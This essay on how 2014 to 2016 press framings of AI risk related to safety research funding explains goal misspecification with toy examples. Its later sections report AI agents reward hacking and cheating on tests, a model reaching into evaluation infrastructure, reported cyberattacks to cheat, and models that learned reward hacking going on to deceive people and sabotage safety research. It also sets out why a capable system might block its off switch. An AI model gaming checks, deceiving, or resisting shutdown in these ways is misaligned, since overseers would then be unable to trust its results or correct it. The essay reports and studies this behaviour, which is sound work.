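# How Public and Media Framings of AI Risk Shaped Which Safety Research Got Funded, 2014 to 2016

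## What the press reported and what safety research existed, 2014 to 2016

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. At the start of 2014, a handful of small institutes worked on it. By the end of 2016, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had publicly warned about AI, Musk had given millions for safety research, and the United States Senate had held a hearing on AI. Some people who have written about the period think press coverage made AI safety look foolish and held it back, while others think the coverage brought in the field's funding.

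*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to the subject, suggests that sensational coverage has probably left many AI researchers with "Terminator-aversion", a habit of dismissing any mention of AI risk as Hollywood pseudoscience. This is a plausible guess about how researchers think. The catalogue also lists a related fear, that public talk of danger would make AI research lose its funding and bring on another "AI winter", a period of years with little money or interest. In contrast, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, write that publicity around one book "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding.

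There is evidence that publicity from famous people removed one reason for ignoring AI risk but gave skeptics another. The 2015 essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reports that in 2007 people dismissed the topic because only "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates spoke up, the objection became that no real AI experts were worried.

The dispute continues. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues that presenting the field as ordinary technological safety could bring it more money and support. However, it objects to the emphasis on human extinction rather than to film robots.

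In 2014, many safety researchers were concerned about goal misspecification, in which a system competently pursues an objective that doesn't match what its designers want. The press often presented other scenarios. In the evil-robot framing, a machine, usually an armed robot, turns on people out of malice. In the sentience framing, the trouble begins when a machine becomes conscious or acquires a will of its own. Similar confusion appeared outside the press. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked for good arguments against worrying about AI, and in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) its staff agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that many critics were attacking the wrong scenario. These critics discussed conscious machines driven by negative emotions instead of a system faithfully pursuing a badly specified objective.

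### Framing, volume and tone

"Framing" here has the technical meaning Entman gave it in *Framing* (1993). To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, in order to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. A frame need not include all four parts. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

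The choice of what to emphasize can strongly affect people's decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. Only 22 percent chose the same programme when it was described as letting 400 people die.

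A framing of AI risk affects research funding through the remedy it suggests. If the danger is a malicious machine, the obvious responses are a ban or a reliable off switch. If the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious, people can reasonably wait for signs of consciousness. If the danger is a badly written objective, the response is research into how to specify objectives, which can start immediately. A donor who had encountered only the first two framings would have little reason to fund that research.

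Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because salience depends on what readers already believe. Even a single passing mention can be highly salient if it matches an image the reader already has, and most newspaper readers in 2014 knew robots from films.

Framing is also separate from the volume and tone of coverage. Entman criticized researchers who add up positive and negative messages and think they have found the meaning. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) kept these measures separate in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. They found 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, and coded 399 of them for topic, frame and tone. They sampled in proportion to each year's output, so the sample also roughly reflects volume, with about 10 coded articles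 from 2014, 24 from 2015 and 67 from 2016. The sparse coverage in 2014 was fairly cheerful, since the articles from before 2015 were mostly positive or mixed in tone, and six of the ten from 2014 were mainly about business.

These newspapers ran few articles on AI in the year of the most famous warnings, and the coverage was rarely gloomy. Ten articles is a tiny sample, though, and Chuan and her colleagues coded only general frames, which recorded whether a story dealt with individuals or society and with a single event or a broad theme. They also counted threats and science fiction as topics, but those counts don't show whether an article about a threat featured an evil robot.

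### The events of 2014 to 2016

In May 2014 Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent, a British newspaper. They opened with a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas and warned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all", and that little serious research on the matter existed outside four non-profit institutes. They did not describe machines turning malicious or becoming conscious, but they also did not explain how control might fail or discuss the machines' objectives.

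That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI systems that far exceed human ability in nearly every field. He argued that such a system, pursuing a flawed goal, could cause human extinction. Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). The book got the press interested in the topic, but coverage did not always convey its argument. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, complained that mischaracterisations of Bostrom and his endorsers "abound in the media". Bostrom had granted that advanced AI might be decades away, and argued that making it safe could be hard enough to justify starting now, but columnists kept answering him by pointing out how limited present AI was.

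On 24 October, Musk answered an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by saying, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He then described the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control the demon and turns out to be wrong. The full remark is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. He also said that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

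Reporters emphasized different parts of Musk's remark. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described a technology that could spin out of its inventors' control, which is close to what Musk meant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* focused on the machines in its headline and introduced HAL as a "sentient computer antagonist". Live Science called HAL "murderous". Musk himself brought up the demon and HAL, so the press was not solely responsible for the imagery.

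On 2 December 2014, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The interviewer had asked about an upgrade to the software he used to speak. Hawking worried that an AI system could redesign itself faster than evolution can improve people. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* used the subheading "Rise of the robots" for part of the story. That same month, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the idea of an existential threat.

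From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by Tegmark, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) records that there was "no media present" and that nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The meeting led to a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", which parts of the press reported as a plan to protect mankind from machines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and was then transforming AI. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants the same month.

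In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written a few weeks after the conference, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) attributed its timing to deep learning and sudden progress in image recognition, speech recognition and autonomous vehicles, which had made distant effects on society look close. He did not cite press coverage as a cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to fund the conference.

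In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory. *Timeline of AI safety* lists its founding among the signs that AI safety was entering the mainstream. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, stated safety questions in machine learning terms, and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference took place the same year. The White House published a report on the future of AI in October 2016, and a Senate subcommittee held the Senate's first hearing on AI in November.

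### How small the field was

GiveWell's August 2015 survey lists five organisations working on risks from advanced AI, only two of which had been running long enough to have a budget worth reporting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. The Cambridge centre and a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford were new, and volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute. Together, the two established institutes had a little over $2 million a year, and not all of it went to AI, because the Oxford group studied threats to humanity in general. By comparison, Google paid about $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

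AI safety research had little money, and GiveWell found that very little of the attention to its problems came from people with real expertise in machine learning. MIRI, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 under another name, worked on mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports results that include a theory of "reflective oracle machines", meant to help model agents that reason about other agents as powerful as themselves, and a technique for a theorem-proving program. Little of this work would have been useful to someone training neural networks in 2014.

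The indifference was mutual. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a safety researcher who was entering machine learning in those years, describes colleagues dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy". They dismissed Russell, who had co-written the field's main textbook and had been raising the issue since 2013, as "good old fashioned AI", meaning that he predated the methods that now worked. A memoir by a committed participant is weak evidence about a whole profession, but both dismissals concerned academic background and methods rather than killer robots.

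This matters for any argument about what the press did. The gap between the safety institutes and machine learning was already there before the headlines of 2014, so those headlines did not create it, though they may have kept it open. (The film robots are older than the institutes, admittedly, and their influence is harder to date.)

### Three claims, and what could test them

The delay claim is that the evil-robot and sentience framings delayed work on goal misspecification or slowed its growth. The redirection claim is that they moved money or attention from that work to other subjects. The opposite claim is that press attention, however distorted, brought the field money it would not otherwise have had.

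These claims are compatible, since publicity could have increased total funding and sent most of the increase elsewhere. The claims about delay and redirection depend on what would have happened without the two framings but with everything else unchanged, for example if the press had published just as many articles with better explanations. The claim about money depends on what would have happened if the press had written much less.

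In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted the literature and found a significant increase in research since 2015. This counts against the view that the coverage of 2014 smothered the field. It doesn't rule out a delay, because research might have grown faster under calmer coverage, and their count includes subjects such as explainability as well as the problem of objectives. Deep learning also took off in the same years, and Burden and colleagues credit both it and Bostrom's book with drawing in talent and funding. Better evidence for delay would be testimony from researchers who wanted to do the work but stayed away out of embarrassment, or from funders who turned it down for that reason.

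The useful records for testing redirection are lists of grants by subject, hearing transcripts and policy documents. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traced the public warnings of prestigious people from outside AI into government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, which is evidence that the speakers reached policymakers. Evidence of redirection must also show that goal misspecification lost what another subject gained. For example, a grant to study autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human supervision, counts only if the money would otherwise have gone to research on goal misspecification. Such competition for money was at least possible, since the Future of Life Institute received more than 300 applications, which together requested nearly ten times what Musk had given.

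Testing whether press attention brought money requires knowing donors' stated reasons and the order of events. Musk was recommending Bostrom's book in August 2014, made headlines in October, and gave his $10 million in January 2015. Because he was a source of the coverage before he donated, it is hard to credit the coverage with persuading him. GiveWell's staff also knew the arguments before the headlines. They paused their investigation when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, attended it, and then resumed their work using the open letter and the research priorities. MIRI also prepared to grow, with a series of six summer workshops for newcomers, because it expected the conference, which no journalists attended, to create momentum.

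## Goal misspecification, which needs neither malice nor consciousness

A few lines of mathematics are enough to define goal misspecification. Designers want a system to maximise some quantity R, the true reward. R is often hard to measure or to put into code, so they write down a substitute, R′, which researchers call the proxy. The system then chooses the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that maximises R′. Let J(π) be the amount of R that a policy π produces on average, let π* be the policy with the highest J, and let π′ be the policy that the system chooses. Then:

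loss = J(π*) − J(π′)

The loss is zero when the best policy for R′ is also a best policy for R. Otherwise it measures how much the designers have given up by writing R′ instead of R.

A hypothetical cleaning robot has 10 dirty tiles and 10 minutes. Its designers want clean tiles, so R is the number of tiles that are clean. The robot earns 1 point for each tile with no visible dirt, so R′ is the number of tiles that look clean. Cleaning a tile takes 2 minutes, and covering it takes half a minute. The idea of covering dirt comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which imagines an office robot that hides messes under material it can't see through.

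| Policy | Minutes used | Points (R′) | Truly clean tiles (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean five tiles | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cover all ten | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Clean three, cover seven | 9.5 | 10 | 3 |

Covering everything earns 10 points, twice as much as cleaning. The mixed policy also earns 10, so a robot maximizing its score has no reason to prefer it. If the robot takes the quicker route and covers everything, it leaves no clean tiles when it could have left five, a loss of 5.

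One can predict this from the two times, the number of tiles and the scoring rule, without assuming that the robot hates its owner or is aware of deceiving anyone. Adding either assumption would not change the totals. The robot is also very good at its task as the designers scored it. The harm comes from its extra skill, since a clumsier robot that couldn't handle covers would have left five clean tiles.

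Some gaps between R and R′ are harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues described a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. The paper also proved that when a system can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

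That standard is very strict, because a proxy fails it by putting even one pair of policies in the wrong order, and plenty of proxies that fail it may work well in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy produces less true reward than some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. By that test, the tile robot is reward hacking when compared with a robot that cleans, but not when compared with an idle robot, which leaves no clean tile either.

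### Why a capable system has reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose the owner will switch the tile robot off after one minute unless the robot spends that minute blocking the switch. If it keeps working, it covers two tiles and earns 2 points. If it blocks the switch, it has nine minutes left, covers every tile in five of them, and earns 10 points.

Correcting the score does not remove this incentive. A robot that earned points only for truly clean tiles would finish none in the first minute, but four if it blocked the switch. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, good or bad, if the system can foresee what the switch does and can interfere with it, though the chess programs of 2014 could do neither.

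The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made the general argument years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His standard example was a robot with the harmless goal of playing good chess. The robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because more computing power would improve its play, and to resist having its goal changed, because a new goal would mean less chess.

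This robot would look hostile to the person reaching for the switch. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison fits the behaviour, but anyone who remembered only the sociopath would come away with the evil-robot framing familiar from films. Journalists therefore did not have to invent that framing, because they could find it in the researchers' own examples.

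Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled audience members who stood up "red in the face" to object to the argument, and critics who called it "anthropomorphizing" or thought it applied only to evolved or emotional systems. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly objects that the argument relies too heavily on an analogy with living things, and adds that people control the goals of a properly designed system from outside. The first objection does not seem to apply to the tile robot, which has no evolutionary history and only compares 2 points with 10. The point about design is stronger, since Omohundro himself thought designers could counteract the drives. He also allowed for odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

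Other critics expected powerful systems to cooperate with people or leave them alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) answered them with a mathematical model of an agent that acts across many regions of a universe and has no preferences about some of them. The agent generally still takes resources from those regions whenever it gains at least as much as it uses to take them, because extra resources never hurt its plans elsewhere. It trades with others only while trade gains it more than force would. The theorems are simple and show that an agent can harm people it is indifferent to, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the results hold for the real world only insofar as the model does.

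*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, November 2016) offered a possible remedy. It studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure which actions would. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If she switches the robot off exactly when the action would be harmful, waiting is worth 5 on average, so the robot does better by leaving her able to switch it off.

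The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting for the person's decision is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate misplaced deference with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

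A 2025 follow-up, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the compatible result that a robot certain of a person's preferences will disable its off switch when that person makes mistakes.

### What researchers had written by 2016

The worry about misspecified goals long predates the media coverage. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The paper also cites an example from the 2010 edition of Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

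In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng defined inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. This was an early form of value learning, which aims to infer what people want so that nobody has to write the objective by hand. One difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Another is that a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself instead of bringing it to its owner. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as possible, but the most efficient way to do a task is often not the best way to teach it.

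"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", published in June 2016, treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward, but both players receive it, so both gain if she teaches it to the robot. In one example, the person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips. The robot might take this as a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each to signal that she hardly minds, the robot can make 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of her own output by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

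*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared the same month, from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and used the cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- Reward hacking: it hides messes, or shuts off its vision so that it finds none.
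- Scalable oversight: it must learn to throw out candy wrappers and keep mobile phones, although nobody has time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: it should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Only side effects and reward hacking come directly from a wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when designers can judge the results but can't practically do so often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even if the objective is correct. A count of papers on "AI safety" therefore includes a good deal of work on problems other than goal misspecification.

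Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong objectives have general causes beyond individual designers' mistakes. One cause is that a robot can check its work only through imperfect sensors. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A cleaning robot might normally use more bleach the more it cleans, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. They suggested remedies tentatively. Capping the reward, for example, would discourage extreme strategies but would not stop the robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

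The paper also criticised the public discussion for dwelling on superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives, which Amodei and colleagues thought had led to imprecise speculation. In an accompanying post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". On this view, the public had heard about the right fault, but in machines too remote from existing ones. GiveWell's staff and Russell, by contrast, had complained about critics who discussed the wrong fault.

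At least one funder had described this problem by 2016. In a post that year, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wrote about mismatches between the goals programmers intend and the goals they formally specify. He gave the example of a system that learns to play video games by maximising a reward signal. A much more capable version might alter its reward sensor to always report the maximum, then avoid shutdown for as long as possible. He called this a formally correct solution that was probably not the desired one.

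A vivid demonstration came only in December 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Here R is finishing quickly, R′ is the score, and the best policy for R′ never reaches the finish line.

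There were older cases, such as an evolutionary program that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. But reporters writing about AI risk in 2014 had mostly thought experiments to draw on, and a hypothetical chess robot was less compelling than HAL. This may help explain the coverage. The shortage of real cases also means that researchers who doubted the problem then had seen little direct evidence of it.

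### Reward hacking in 2026

That evidence now exists. It matters to the delay claim because it shows that any delay was harmful, although it can't show whether the press caused a delay.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that every model it examined tried to cheat on some of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task, and the term does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which the institute attributes to differences in training.

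Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what leads AI agents to cheat by giving them programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the fault. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, 7 percent of those working alone in the basic set-up cheated. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to raise the rate. Of 68 agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and were not told. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated.

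The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so changing what the system appeared to reward was enough to change their behaviour. The teammate's code also showed agents how to pass, which probably explains part of the effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the rates may not carry over to other work.

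Some recent models also represent the process that grades them, which the boat did not need to do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

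They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, none of which had safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24 percent if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. OpenAI did not release these versions, but the results show that training for capability can make a model more responsive to its grader than to its developers. The test measures only how behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader, not whether the model is conscious.

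The results of reward hacking can closely resemble malice. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, reports that OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. He also describes Anthropic research which found that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. A scoring fault can therefore produce a system that behaves badly well beyond the original task. Film portrayals get some of this behaviour right but omit this cause.

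Asking models not to cheat has had limited success. Rogero reproduces figures from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Reward hacking occurred in 80 percent of attempts at one task. The rate was still 80 percent when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95 percent when the model was asked to use methods that the task's designer likely intended. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking during training but did not prevent it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training a model to have a particular character did not prevent it either.

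According to Rogero, making tests harder to exploit helps, but more capable models also find more ways to cheat. Cheating has begun to interfere with measuring what models can do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimates of the length of software task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

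## The evil-robot framing and how common it was

Malice is essential to the evil-robot framing, in which a machine harms people because it hates them or wants to rule them. The machine usually also has a body, carries a weapon and revolts against its makers, which makes the danger easy to picture.

Those other parts also appear without malice. A drone that picks its own targets has a body and a weapon, and the tile robot's blocking of its off switch for eight points is a minor form of revolt. The phrase "killer robot" can cover all these dangers, although they have different causes and remedies.

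| What "killer robot" can mean | Why people get hurt | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A malevolent machine | The machine wants to hurt them | Don't build it, or keep a reliable off switch |
| An autonomous weapon | Someone deploys it, and it selects the targets itself | A ban, or stricter rules of war |
| Loss of control through a bad goal | Hurting them helps the machine reach its goal, or costs it nothing | Research on how to specify goals |

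In 2015 "killer robots" often meant autonomous weapons. That July, according to The Conversation's *Open letter: we must stop killer robots before they are built*, more than 1,000 researchers in AI and robotics called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Hawking, Musk and Tallinn signed both that letter and the January letter on robust and beneficial AI, so a reader could easily have taken the two for one campaign. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also reported on the January letter and on Musk's $10 million.

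### Skynet's motive

Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films, is probably the best-known evil machine in fiction. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis on AI in the news, retells its story. A defence company builds Skynet so that the American military can respond to attacks faster and without human error. Skynet becomes self-aware, its makers try to deactivate it, and it concludes that humanity wants to destroy it. In Obozintsev's reading, it then tries to wipe people out to carry out its original programming.

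Skynet is close to Omohundro's chess robot. It can't perform its task once somebody deactivates it, so it acts against the people who might do so. Its androids have bodies and weapons, and the revolt is obvious, but the plot works without hatred, so the most famous example of the framing lacks the element that the definition above treats as essential.

HAL, the computer that Live Science called "murderous", is a similar case. In the 1984 sequel, *2010*, viewers learn that HAL's designers had given it conflicting objectives. Its basic programming was to process information accurately, but it had orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew.

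Skynet's story only partly resembles the researchers' argument. Its rebellion begins with self-awareness, which belongs to the sentience framing, and it is unclear from Obozintsev's summary whether anybody specified its goal badly. Most viewers presumably remember the metal skeletons better than the motive. Still, a journalist who mentioned Skynet had not necessarily misunderstood the problem, so a count of references to the Terminator does not measure how often journalists used the evil-robot framing.

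### What the content analyses counted

Fast and Horvitz (2017) made the longest count, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid crowdworkers read each paragraph, rated its outlook from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed.

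Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s, but from a very low level. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years, fewer than 3 per 100 paragraphs.

Even the count of 231 mentions may be too high. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers chose it, because several of the hopes and fears were rare. They checked this rule only on military uses of AI, where 19 percent of the accepted labels were wrong. At the same error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Requiring two votes removed the mistakes in that test but also lost 41 percent of the genuine cases.

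The definitions are a bigger difficulty. Fast and Horvitz described loss of control to the workers with the example of "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", the second being a film about a humanoid robot that escapes from its maker. Robotic soldiers and killer drones went under military applications, and machines that kill or replace humanity could go under a harmful "singularity", so an evil robot might appear in any of three categories. Loss of control also included sober reporting, and one of their example paragraphs, from a 2009 report about computer scientists debating whether to limit some research, counts the same as a paragraph about Skynet.

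Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched a wider range of American outlets for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found 125,567 articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI, of which 480, or about 4 in every 1,000, used what they called the Killer Robots frame. The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the frame that presented AI as a race between countries or companies.

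The overall share is low partly because three press-release services supplied about 43 percent of the articles in the database, and a company announcing a product has little reason to mention killer robots. The New York Times supplied about 3 percent of the articles but 121 of the 480 that used the frame. The frame appeared in roughly 3 percent of the newspaper's AI coverage, about eight times the overall rate.

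The search also missed some cases. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six, or 2.4 percent, in which it had overlooked one of the four frames they were studying. The search had found a frame in only 2.6 percent of all the AI articles, so the true totals could be about twice as high, although an estimate based on six articles is uncertain.

This study also mixes the meanings of "killer robot". Imbrie and colleagues defined the frame as a future in which weapons choose and attack targets without supervision, but they searched for "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control" along with "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war". Reports on an arms treaty or on Bostrom's book could therefore both match. One of their examples is a CNN story with a headline about "out-of-control killer robots", in which an American general argued for keeping the ethical rules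 of war.

The 2015 peak is therefore hard to interpret. Imbrie and colleagues note that it coincided with a busy year for the campaign against autonomous weapons. It also coincided with the January open letter, and articles with the frame mentioned Musk more often than anyone else. Imbrie and colleagues left "terminator" out of the search because it brought in too many irrelevant articles, though the word appears in 71 of the 480 articles.

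Two smaller studies, in which people read whole stories, provide more detail about the content. Obozintsev drew 64 stories at random from coverage between 2007 and 2017 in The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and CNN. She found that 43 presented AI as social progress and 21 presented it as a Pandora's box, a technology that might run out of control. The count of 21 is unreliable because she and a second coder may have agreed on that frame mostly by chance.

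Only nine of the 64 stories referred to a fictional AI. The Terminator came up four times, typically in stories about autonomous weapons. One of these reported a debate within the American military about how much independence to give such weapons, which it called "The Terminator Conundrum". HAL came up three times, in stories about machines that might sound or think like people. Journalists don't seem to have used either reference to describe a machine that hates people.

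Chuan and colleagues judged threat to be the main topic of 34 of the 399 newspaper articles they studied, and science fiction the main topic of 15. They also rated how specifically the articles discussed risks, and found them fairly specific about job losses, privacy and misuse but vague about threats to human existence. If an article doesn't explain why a machine would attack anyone, readers have to guess, and many would probably draw on films.

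### How reporters presented the January 2015 letter

Coverage of the open letter shows how the researchers' argument could change in the press. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and does not mention robots, extinction or superintelligence. The signatories hoped for an end to disease and poverty, and noted that AI research had so far produced techniques mostly "neutral with respect to purpose". They also wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which states the goal misspecification problem but does not explain why it is hard.

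CNET, a technology news site, ran the story under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). The first sentence described a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which Statt said was decades away. This image includes malice and revolt, but no robot body or weapon. Omohundro had also used the sociopath comparison. Although the headline was about a different problem, Statt also quoted the letter's clause about AI systems doing what we want, so anyone who read on saw the researchers' problem in their own words.

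Other outlets varied in how much they used the evil-robot framing. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* was calm in both headline and text. Phys.org gave its story a neutral headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), but illustrated it with a photograph of a humanoid robot. IFLScience came closest to the full framing when it wrote in a picture caption that leading thinkers wanted to "prevent the creation of terminators".

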